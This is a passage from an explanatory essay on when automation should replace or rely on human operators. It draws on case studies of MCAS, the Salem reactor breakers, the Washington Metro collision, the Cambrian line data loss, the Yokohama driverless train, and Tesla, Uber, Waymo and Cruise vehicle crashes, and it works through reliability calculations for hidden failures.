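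Limiting how far automation can move a control helps when sensor comparison misses a fault. The original MCAS had such a limit, but it applied to each activation separately, so repeated activations could exceed it. To be useful, the limit has to apply to the total movement. However, a limit that stops the system from overpowering the pilot also stops it from saving an unconscious one. The fighter system that pulls up to avoid hitting the ground, for example, needs enough authority to fly the whole recovery.

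The last remedy is to give pilots a clear way to disconnect the automation. On Qantas 72, turning off the autopilot did not turn off the protection. On the MAX, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim motor. A better switch would have disabled MCAS alone, though the pilots would still have needed to know that MCAS was the problem.

Automation can also be too easy to disconnect. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing gear problem when a light force on the control wheel switched off altitude hold. They didn't notice, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. At Nagoya, the crew pushed hard on the column, but this did not disconnect the autopilot in the mode it was in. Designers therefore have to choose a disconnect force that pilots won't apply by accident, make it work in every mode, and clearly alert the crew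 to the change.

Even if the switch that disconnects the automation works perfectly, the pilot must still judge when to use it. Sheridan and Nadler observe that both disconnecting automation in an emergency and leaving it on have led to disaster.

### Are these only design faults?

Advocates of full automation can reply that bad designs caused all these accidents and that better designs would fix the problem. Boeing could correct MCAS on every aircraft with a software update, but there is no equivalent way to correct the errors of every pilot. A pilotless MAX might even have had a safer MCAS. Because nobody would have been on board to respond in four seconds, Boeing would have had to classify an unwanted activation as catastrophic, and a system that relied on a single sensor could not have met that standard.

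This is a good reply for MCAS. Boeing could have built the safer version from the start, and the presence of pilots made it easier to accept the less safe one. Having a pilot on board does not justify designing a function that relies on the pilot to correct its failures.

But an update corrects only a fault that somebody has found. Airbus had three sensors, a filter and millions of hours of experience, yet one dangerous combination of data spikes still got past the filter. The crews of Qantas 72, the Lufthansa A321, the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash, and two earlier flights of the Turkish aircraft all dealt with failures the designers had not prevented. A pilotless aircraft would have to handle such failures itself, for example by switching to simpler controls when its measurements are inconsistent. This may work for many faults, but its designers would again have to decide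 in advance what counts as inconsistent.

Human rescues can also hide a fault. The Lion Air crew saved their flight, but the next crew took off with the same sensor and without a full account of what had happened. Pilots are a more useful backup if the airline treats every such rescue as a failure of the automation and repairs the cause before the next flight.

The better safety record of automated airliners includes flights that pilots rescued, so it can't settle whether pilots should be removed. Anyone proposing to remove pilots would have to find every place where the safety assessment assumes a pilot's response, then replace that response with something whose reliability can be tested. For MCAS alone, finding those assumptions would have meant searching documents so fragmented that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had difficulty judging whether the system complied with the rules.

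## Automatic safety systems that fail without anyone noticing

The crews could see or feel the effects of the faults in MCAS and the autothrottle. A protective system can also fail by doing nothing, which may leave no sign of the fault. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is as silent as a working one in a room without smoke. Such a fault is a hidden failure, which shows only when somebody tests the system or an emergency occurs.

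People notice most faults in equipment that is in constant use. If a pump burns out, the flow stops and somebody goes to look. But an automatic brake may not be needed for years because the driver always brakes in time, and during those years the trains run the same whether or not it works. Similarly, the disabled high-level switch at Buncefield had no visible effect until the tank overflowed.

Designers have two main defences against hidden failures. They can make a system fail-safe, so that a fault triggers the protective action. For example, if an electric current holds a train's brakes off, the brakes come on when the wire breaks. The unneeded action is a nuisance, but people notice it. Designers can also have a computer check its own parts many times a second and raise an alarm when one stops responding.

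Neither defence catches every fault. Engineers call the rest "undetected dangerous failures" because they would stop the protection from working and nothing reports them. The symbol λ stands for the rate of these failures.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Take a device with λ = 0.02 a year, or one such fault every 50 years on average. Technicians test it once a year and repair whatever they find. A fault can appear at any time between two tests. On average it appears halfway, so the device is then dead for six months. The average share of time for which the device is dead is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With a test interval of *T* years, the general formula is

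average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If the company tests every five years instead, the result is 0.05. (The formula is an approximation that works while λ*T* is small. The exact figure for five years is 0.048.)

A railway that tested 1,000 of these devices every year would find about 20 that had failed. At any moment, about ten would not be working, and nobody would know which. If each device faces one dangerous situation every ten years, it will fail to respond about once in 1,000 years if tested yearly, and about once in 200 years if tested every five years.

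The formula is accurate only if the test finds every fault. Suppose it misses one fault in ten, and those faults remain until an overhaul after ten years. The faults it finds contribute 0.009 to the probability of failure, and the faults it misses contribute 0.010. The total is 0.019, nearly double the 0.010 given by the formula, and testing more often would reduce only the contribution from the faults the test can find.

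The formula also holds only if technicians leave the device working after each test. If they forget to switch it back on after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, that adds about 0.01 to the fraction of time the device is out of service, however often they test.

### Two devices and a shared cause

Adding a second device, or channel, improves reliability because either one can provide the protection. As with paired sensors, common-cause failure limits the benefit. Engineers account for this by assuming that some faults, here 10 percent, affect both channels.

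Each device then has separate faults at a rate of 0.018 a year, and shared faults occur at 0.002 a year. With yearly tests, the probability that separate faults have disabled both devices is 0.018² / 3, or about 0.0001. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because both devices are most likely to be disabled just before a test, so their periods of highest risk coincide. Shared faults add 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, which is about 90 percent of the total of about 0.0011.

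| | From separate faults | From shared faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One device, yearly tests** | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| **Two devices, yearly tests, no shared faults** | 0.00013 | None | 0.00013 |
| **Two devices, yearly tests, 10% shared** | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| **Three devices, yearly tests, 10% shared** | Almost none | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| **Two devices, six-monthly tests, 10% shared** | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

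Adding a third device of the same kind barely reduces the risk here, while testing the first two twice as often halves it. Making the second device work on a different principle would also help. The 10 percent figure is the weak point of the calculation because it usually rests on judgement. If the true share is 20 percent, the total risk with two devices nearly doubles.

### Safety integrity levels

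The international standard IEC 61508, from which the process industry's IEC 61511 derives, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the levels correspond to these ranges:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| **2** | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| **3** | 0.001 to 0.0001 |
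| **4** | 0.0001 to 0.00001 |

The single device with yearly tests is on the border between levels 1 and 2. The pair reaches level 2 and just misses level 3. A device suitable for level 2 provides only a level 1 function if the company that buys it tests it every five years. For functions that work all the time, such as detecting trains, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures, which must be below one per 100 million hours for level 4.

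The standard also prescribes how companies should specify, design, check and maintain a safety function, with stricter rules at higher levels. These rules are necessary because λ describes only random failures of parts, and nobody can look up a failure rate for a wrong specification or a bad maintenance habit. Such mistakes caused or concealed the failures at Salem, in Washington, on the Cambrian line and in Yokohama.

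### Salem: two breakers with the same fault

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down quickly by dropping control rods into the core. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the electric power that held the rods up passed through two circuit breakers in series. Opening either breaker would drop the rods, so the plant had two channels for shutting down the reactor.

On February 25, 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low while the first Salem reactor was running at 12 percent power. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC.

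Investigators then discovered that the same thing had happened three days earlier, on February 22. The operators had shut the reactor down by hand, and the breakers had failed to respond to an automatic signal. The plant's review of that event concentrated on why the operators had needed to act. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice* notes that control-room indications and computer data showed the breakers' failure, but the staff did not realise it and restarted the reactor. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

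The part that responds to the automatic signal had stuck in both breakers. The NRC attributed this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The part was fail-safe in the usual sense, because it was supposed to open the breaker whenever it lost voltage, so a cut wire would have shut the reactor down. However, that design did not protect against a worn latch. If each breaker had failed independently on 1 demand in 100, both would have failed together on only 1 demand in 10,000, but they failed together twice in four days.

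The operators succeeded partly because the manual switch also activated a second mechanism in each breaker, the shunt trip, which the automatic signal was not wired to reach. A person can therefore be a valuable backup without being more reliable than the machine, if the person's controls use different parts.

In 1983 the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* to every reactor operator in the country. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", meaning a foreseeable disturbance in which the automatic shutdown fails. Among other changes, plants then had to connect the automatic shutdown signal to the shunt trip, which the manual signal already used, and improve their maintenance and their reviews of unplanned shutdowns. A better review on February 22 would have found the fault before the restart.

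An NRC task force also proposed a second, different shutdown system for reactors of Salem's make. At a meeting on the task force's report, W. Kerr pointed out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, and asked how a second system would address that. He also found no convincing estimate of how reliable the existing systems were, or how reliable the NRC wanted them to be. His question about the second system is a good one, since a plant that neglects one shutdown system may neglect two. But using different equipment would make it less likely that one maintenance mistake disables both.

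The NRC had already debated a rule on such failures for about a decade. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) recommended requiring design improvements that would either shut reactors down more reliably or limit the consequences of a failure to shut down. The final rule of 1984 requires reactors of Salem's type to have separate automatic equipment that stops the turbine and starts the emergency water supply. It requires a second shutdown system only for some other makes. The remedy for Salem was therefore mostly more automation, though operators kept the manual shutdown switch.

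### Washington: a train that the equipment could not detect

The Washington Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. The receiver uses this signal to hold up a relay, an electrically operated switch. While the relay is up, the equipment treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops. The relay also drops if a wire breaks or the power fails, and trains then stop needlessly.

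The flaw in this fail-safe design is that anything resembling the signal can hold the relay up. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how one transmitter's electronics produced unwanted bursts of signal. These reached the receiver through the metal rack and the shared power supply rather than the rails, so the relay stayed up while a train stood in the section.

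On June 22, 2009, train 214 entered that section slowly, close behind another train. The equipment sends speed commands only to sections it registers as occupied, and a train that receives no commands stops as a fail-safe. Train 214 therefore stopped in the section where the equipment could not detect it. Its operator thought the train ahead had caused the stop and expected the commands to return. Train 112 was following under automatic control. Its permitted speed fell to zero, then returned to 55 mph after 39 seconds. About 48 seconds later, train 112 hit the back of train 214. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of train 112.

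The fault in this section of track had probably been there for only a few days. A crew had replaced a part between the rails on June 16 and 17, and the transmitter's power went from 30 to 55 percent. When investigators later tested different settings, the section detected trains at 30 and 60 percent but not at 55. Most trains could have rolled through before losing much speed, then received commands again in the next section.

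The control centre had an alarm for sections that wrongly appeared empty, which went off about 3,000 times a week. Alarms for sections that wrongly appeared occupied went off about 5,000 times a week. Together, they averaged about one alarm every 75 seconds. Metro had classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. If all trace of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software removed the train from the screen without an alarm, because what had vanished was usually not a real train.

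A controller was therefore unlikely to notice. But about 100 of the 3,000 track circuits produced most of these alarms, so Metro could have made the alarms far more useful by repairing those circuits.

Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when trains nearly collided twice near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. Old data later showed that this circuit had been malfunctioning since at least 1988. Metro responded with a better test, in which technicians lay a metal connection across the rails at several points to imitate a train. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision knew about it. The test would have found the fault if the crew had used it after the work in June. In terms of the formula, Metro's nominal test interval was short, but the test its technicians used could not find this fault.

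The operator of train 112 was the last safeguard against a collision. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed, so she had probably seen the stopped train, but too late to avoid hitting it. She had been monitoring the train while it ran automatically, and her display showed a permitted speed of 55 mph.

After the collision, Metro had its operators drive by hand, which gave them more reason to watch the track but did not repair the faulty part. Operators driving by hand still get their permitted speed from the same track circuits, and the operator of train 214 was driving by hand at the time of the collision. The NTSB addressed the failure more directly in September 2009, when it urged Metro to find and eliminate the unwanted signals. By the end of the year, technicians had tested 1,482 track circuits and found 82 with the same kind of fault, eight of them serious enough to need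 correction. The NTSB also wanted a computer to compare track data continuously and raise an alert when a train disappeared from the data.

Metro restored automatic operation on the Red Line, where the collision happened, in December 2024 and extended it to the other lines in 2025. Operators still ride in the cab. For more than fifteen years, Metro had responded to an equipment fault mainly by having operators drive the trains, although better tests and replacement of the old equipment did more to address the fault.

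### The Cambrian line: restrictions that existed only on a screen

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a signalling computer sends each train its permitted speed, which the driver reads from a display in the cab. The railway introduced this equipment in 2011 as a trial for the rest of Britain. Some temporary speed limits slowed trains before level crossings so that people had enough warning to get across.

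On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically without loading these limits. The next morning, four trains ran without them. One approached a crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Nobody was hurt. If a person at the crossing could see 225 metres along the track, a train at 30 km/h would take 27 seconds to cover that distance, and a train at 80 km/h would take about 10.

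Modern Railways reported that the signallers had no sign of anything abnormal. Network Rail, which runs the track, explains in a summary of RAIB's report that a screen showed the limits as loaded and ready to send. A signaller who checked it carefully would have been reassured, because it did not show what the trains had received. Somebody had to check that on the trains themselves.

RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) records that a driver told the signaller that the cab display was not taking the temporary speed limits into account. These limits had been in place for a long time, so a driver who knew the line could remember them. A driver new to the line might not have noticed the fault, and nobody could have remembered a limit that began that morning. An automatic train that relied on the same data would have continued at 80 km/h all day.

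RAIB did not conclude that the railway should go back to lineside signals. One recommendation asked for a clearer account of the customer's role when the railway buys such a system. Under it, the customer should document the safety evidence it expects from each supplier and choose suppliers able to deliver a safe system. This is a sensible but slow response to a software fault, which the railway cannot easily find by testing the finished equipment. In March 2024, more than six years after the incident, Oliver Stewart of ORR wrote to RAIB that two of the recommendations were closed.

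### Yokohama: a driverless train that ran backwards

Trains on Yokohama's Seaside Line have run without crews since 1994. On 1 June 2019, a train set off from the terminus at Shin-Sugita in the wrong direction. It travelled 24.5 metres and hit the buffers at 25 km/h, injuring 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to a single broken wire.

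Two wires controlled the direction of the motors. One was live when the train was to run outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and the other when it was to run inbound. The outbound wire had been rubbing against the edge of a steel rail inside the train, probably ever since the manufacturer installed it. It broke on an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident.

The train carried on normally because the motor controllers were designed to keep the last direction in memory if both wires were dead. The last direction was outbound, which was correct. At the far end of the line, the inbound wire became live, the memory changed to inbound, and the train returned without trouble. At Shin-Sugita, the outbound wire should have become live but stayed dead. The inbound wire was now dead too, so the controllers used the inbound direction in memory and drove the train towards the buffers.

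Several checks should have prevented this:

- Before departure, equipment on the ground asks the train for its direction setting. The train's answer came from another pair of wires, which select the front cab. These were working, so the ground equipment registered "outbound" and let the train go.
- A detector for backward running compares the turning of the wheels with the direction command. It took that command from the broken wire, so it had nothing to compare.
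- A section of track near the buffers triggers the emergency brake if a train runs too far. The active antenna was at the other end of the train, and entered this section only after the collision, when the train had pushed the buffers back by 86 millimetres.

The designers originally planned to take the signal confirming the train's direction from the wires that control the motors. But a train that stops slightly too far along a platform has to back up a little, and the motor wires would then have shown the opposite direction to the command and caused an error. The designers changed the plan to avoid this error, without realising that they were also removing the check that would have kept the train in the station.

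Inspections did not catch the damaged wire, although the train had a monthly inspection eleven days before the accident and a shorter one two days before. The wire lay in a bundle in a cramped space, and the electrical tests could not check it separately. When it touched the steel, a current of about 65 amps flowed for roughly a quarter of a second, too briefly to trip a 15-amp circuit breaker. The Board thought that a 5-amp breaker serving only the direction wires would very likely have tripped and stopped the train.

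Each part had a good record elsewhere, and only the combination was dangerous. Ordinary trains also use controllers with this memory, but their circuits do not send a command to move unless a direction wire is live. The line's older trains did send that command separately, but their controllers had no memory. The railway, the train manufacturer and the equipment suppliers held more than 60 design meetings without noticing the danger. The railway thought the manufacturer was responsible for the whole design, while the manufacturer thought each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own device.

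A driver could probably have prevented the collision. Assuming steady acceleration, the train was moving at about 14 km/h after four seconds and had covered 8 metres. A driver who braked then at 1 m/s² would have stopped after another 8 metres, well short of the buffers. But a driver would not have found the broken wire any earlier, because the train had run correctly until it turned round.

The Board pointed out that a crew is expected to notice a train running backwards, so a train without a crew needs equipment to do this. It did not ask for drivers. Staff drove the trains by hand for about three months while the company changed the equipment. The ground equipment now confirms the train's direction from the motor wires. The controllers drive the motors only when exactly one direction wire is live, and the emergency brake acts if the train moves while both are dead. The Board also recommended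 that the industry make somebody responsible for how the parts of a driverless system work together, and analyse the system's hazards before designing it. Japan's six other operators of driverless trains already compared several direction signals and kept the train still if the signals did not match.

### Replacing the check that a person provided

People found or contained some of these failures because they had a source of information or a means of acting that was separate from the automatic system. The Salem operators had a switch connected to another mechanism, and the Cambrian driver remembered the old speed limits. Superior judgement mattered less. A control-room attendant who watches a screen showing the same data the computer uses has neither advantage.

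People notice some hidden faults more easily than others. A driver uses the speed display all day and may see that it is wrong, but if an automatic brake has never had to act, only a test will show that it has failed. Removing the driver therefore barely changes the chance of finding a failed brake before an emergency, but it removes the person whose driving usually makes the brake unnecessary.

The loss from removing a driver can be calculated for faults that the driver might see. In the earlier example of a single device with λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, the average probability of failure on demand was 0.01. If an attentive driver would report half of the device's faults within a week, the probability falls to about 0.005, so removing the driver doubles it even though the equipment is the same. The company can make up for this by testing twice as often, but only if the test finds the faults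 that the driver used to notice, and nobody had arranged such a test on the Cambrian line.

When a protective function has failed, even a poor monitor can only help, because there is no correct automatic action to override. But the company doesn't know when this has happened, and the monitor may interfere with the system on days when it works. The earlier break-even condition therefore applies to the whole period, not just the days with a fault.

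A machine can often take over the check if it measures the result instead of repeating the command. It can record whether the breakers opened, which way the wheels are turning, or what speed limit the train has received. As far as possible, the check has to use different wires, sensors and software from the system it monitors, because otherwise the same fault could disable both.

The check will also report disagreements that turn out to be harmless. Metro let thousands of these accumulate until nobody could act on them, and the designers in Yokohama avoided them by taking the signal from another wire. A company that wants the check to work has to pay somebody to investigate each disagreement and accept delays in the meantime. This is fairly easy for a driverless train at a platform, which can wait with its doors open until a technician arrives.

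## Cars, vessels and software agents without a person at the controls

A driverless train with a fault can wait at the platform, but a car may be travelling at 70 mph in traffic when it meets something its software can't handle, and stopping in the lane can cause a crash. Most carmakers have therefore kept a driver to monitor the car. In partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

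Laboratory experiments suggested that people would often be bad at monitoring automation, and fatal crashes have confirmed this. A company can respond by making the person who monitors the car more attentive, or by building a car that doesn't need a person to monitor it.

### Florida, 2016: a driver who rarely touched the wheel

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered.

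The driver was using Autopilot, which combines lane-keeping with a cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. It was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The car sensed the slight turning force that hands put on the wheel, and if it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message and then sounded a chime. The message appeared seven times and the chime sounded six times. A second, louder chime was never needed, so the driver was apparently responding to the warnings, but they did not keep him watching the road. The NTSB concluded that steering force is a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking up.

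Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, and none of the manufacturers that regulators asked had designed their emergency brakes for it at the time. Tesla's instructions in the owner's manual were to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The car could identify the road it was on, but drivers could still use Autopilot on other roads.

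The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long. It asked carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention. It also wanted the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to collect crash reports and the number of miles driven with automation. These recommendations would strengthen the driver's monitoring of the car without changing how driver and car divide the work.

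In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before the first warning. At high speed with no vehicle ahead, the limit became two minutes. The Williston driver's last recorded input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If he let go of the wheel at that moment, the new system would not have warned him in time either. A European rule cited in the report required a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

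Even the European rule would not have helped in a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last 8 seconds. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can react faster than that, and several carmakers now use one. Emergency brakes that recognise a crossing truck would address the danger more directly.

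Effective warnings have proved hard to design. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because crashes had continued after it.

Board member Christopher Hart also pointed out, in a statement attached to the Williston report, that if a driver ignored every warning, the car would stop in its lane, where a truck might hit it from behind. He wrote that airliners would likewise keep their pilots because nobody had found a "graceful exit" for automation that fails or meets a situation its designers didn't foresee. A car on a busy highway has no safe state nearby, in the sense used for trains and tanks.

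### Tempe, 2018: software and operator both fail

Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a mapped route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

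| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Standing still |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Standing still |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
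| **2.6** | Bicycle | Standing still |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| **1.5** | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her |
| **0.2** | Bicycle | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following a lane. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although Uber trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers. By then, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

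When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but she received no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

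The delay probably mattered less than the software's failure to predict her path sooner. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, full braking then could have stopped it just in time. But Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

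The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had arranged to switch it off whenever Uber's software was driving, even though that software wasn't ready for full automation. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

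The operator could have compensated for all of this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and back up with 1 second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

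Uber could have discovered this habit from its video recordings of operators, but it rarely checked them unless somebody reported a problem. It caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018. In the autumn of 2017, it also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person mainly took notes, but having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder for an operator to watch a show.

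The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. It made six recommendations. Among other things, it asked NHTSA to require every company testing such cars to submit a safety assessment, and then to evaluate whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including how it keeps operators attentive. It also asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for inattentive operators, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

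After the crash, Uber changed both its supervision of operators and its software. It restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay before its own system braked, and had the software retain an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the moment of impact. Uber could not have removed the operator in 2018 because its software still needed one.

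### Should carmakers skip partial automation?

In the early 2010s, Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on freeways if the employees kept watching the road. In-car videos showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's sister company Waymo, told reporters about the videos in 2017. He said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google dropped that product and worked on cars that would need no driver.

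The argument for skipping partial automation is that people are bad at supervising a car and get worse at it as the car improves. NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* explains that designers of partial automation assume the driver stays engaged throughout because the systems have considerable limitations. With no person to fall back on, designers would also lose an excuse for weak designs like MCAS on the 737 MAX. Uber's one-second delay, for example, would make no sense in a car with no one to take over.

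One objection to recommending full automation is that a company can skip partial automation in the cars it sells but not in the cars it tests. Someone has to supervise the software until it works, as Uber's operator was supposed to do. Professional testers are easier to manage than customers because an employer can train them, limit their shifts and watch them on video, but the Tempe crash showed that an employer may fail to do so.

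There is only weak evidence for another objection, that waiting for full automation may lead to deaths that partial automation could prevent. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, which are funded by insurers, found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes in the cars they studied. But they have found clear benefits from automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead in their studies. A carmaker could sell emergency braking to everybody now while developing driverless cars separately, and so largely avoid having to choose between partial automation and nothing.

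A more serious objection is that without a person monitoring it, even poorly, the car has to handle every software failure itself. This is easier for a taxi on mapped city streets, which can often stop at the side of the road, than for a private car that has to go anywhere. Skipping partial automation may therefore work for a taxi company but not for a manufacturer whose customers drive through snowstorms.

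Drivers can also cause harm by intervening. NTSB investigators confirmed in July 2026 that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA is also investigating the crash. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires a driver to supervise it.

The confirmed override doesn't establish that the software would have prevented the death. The software might have been driving safely until the driver interfered, which would make this a wrong override. It might also have been driving toward a collision that the driver tried and failed to avoid, or the driver might have pressed the accelerator by mistake. To tell which happened, investigators need to know what the software was commanding just before the override and what it would have done next. In a Tesla, pressing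 the accelerator can override the automatic speed control while the car continues to steer itself, so investigators may not be able to say simply that the system was on or off.

An earlier incident from Uber's testing shows how hard such cases are to classify. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. A count of crashes after human intervention would include this one, although the operator may have prevented a head-on collision.

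### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, has published the most detailed crash comparisons. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with a benchmark for human drivers, based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They adjusted the benchmark for the places where Waymo drives most and for minor injury crashes that people never report to the police.

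Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than expected from the benchmark. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent. The researchers counted crashes regardless of fault, so the comparison does not depend on Waymo's judgment of who caused them.

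The authors work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution. But Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can check that part of the calculation. The human benchmark involves more judgement. If the researchers overestimated how many minor injuries go unreported, for example, Waymo would look better than it should. But such an error would have to be very large to eliminate a difference of 80 or 90 percent.

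The choice of comparison group matters more, because the benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with worn brakes. That works for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car with automatic emergency braking. Waymo partly addressed this in 2022 by simulating reconstructed fatal crashes. Its software avoided 75 percent of them, while a model of a consistently attentive human driver avoided 62.5 percent. This is a much smaller advantage, and it comes from a small set of simulations run by the company.

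The mileage is also too small to show how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without one to show from crash counts alone that they are at least as safe. The paper covers about a fifth of that distance. It excludes freeways, and its four cities get little snow.

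The study also doesn't compare Waymos with and without an attentive monitor. If the cars already have few serious crashes, paying a monitor to ride in every taxi would be an expensive way to prevent the remaining ones.

Waymo's service isn't quite full automation, because its cars still depend on some help from people. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path but doesn't steer. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and the cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. Some waited so long for an answer that they blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble.

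### Problems that crash rates miss

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The designers considered pulling out of traffic a way to reach a safe state, which is usually sensible after a minor side impact but was dangerous here because somebody was under the car. A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, but most people who had just run somebody over would get out and look before moving the car.

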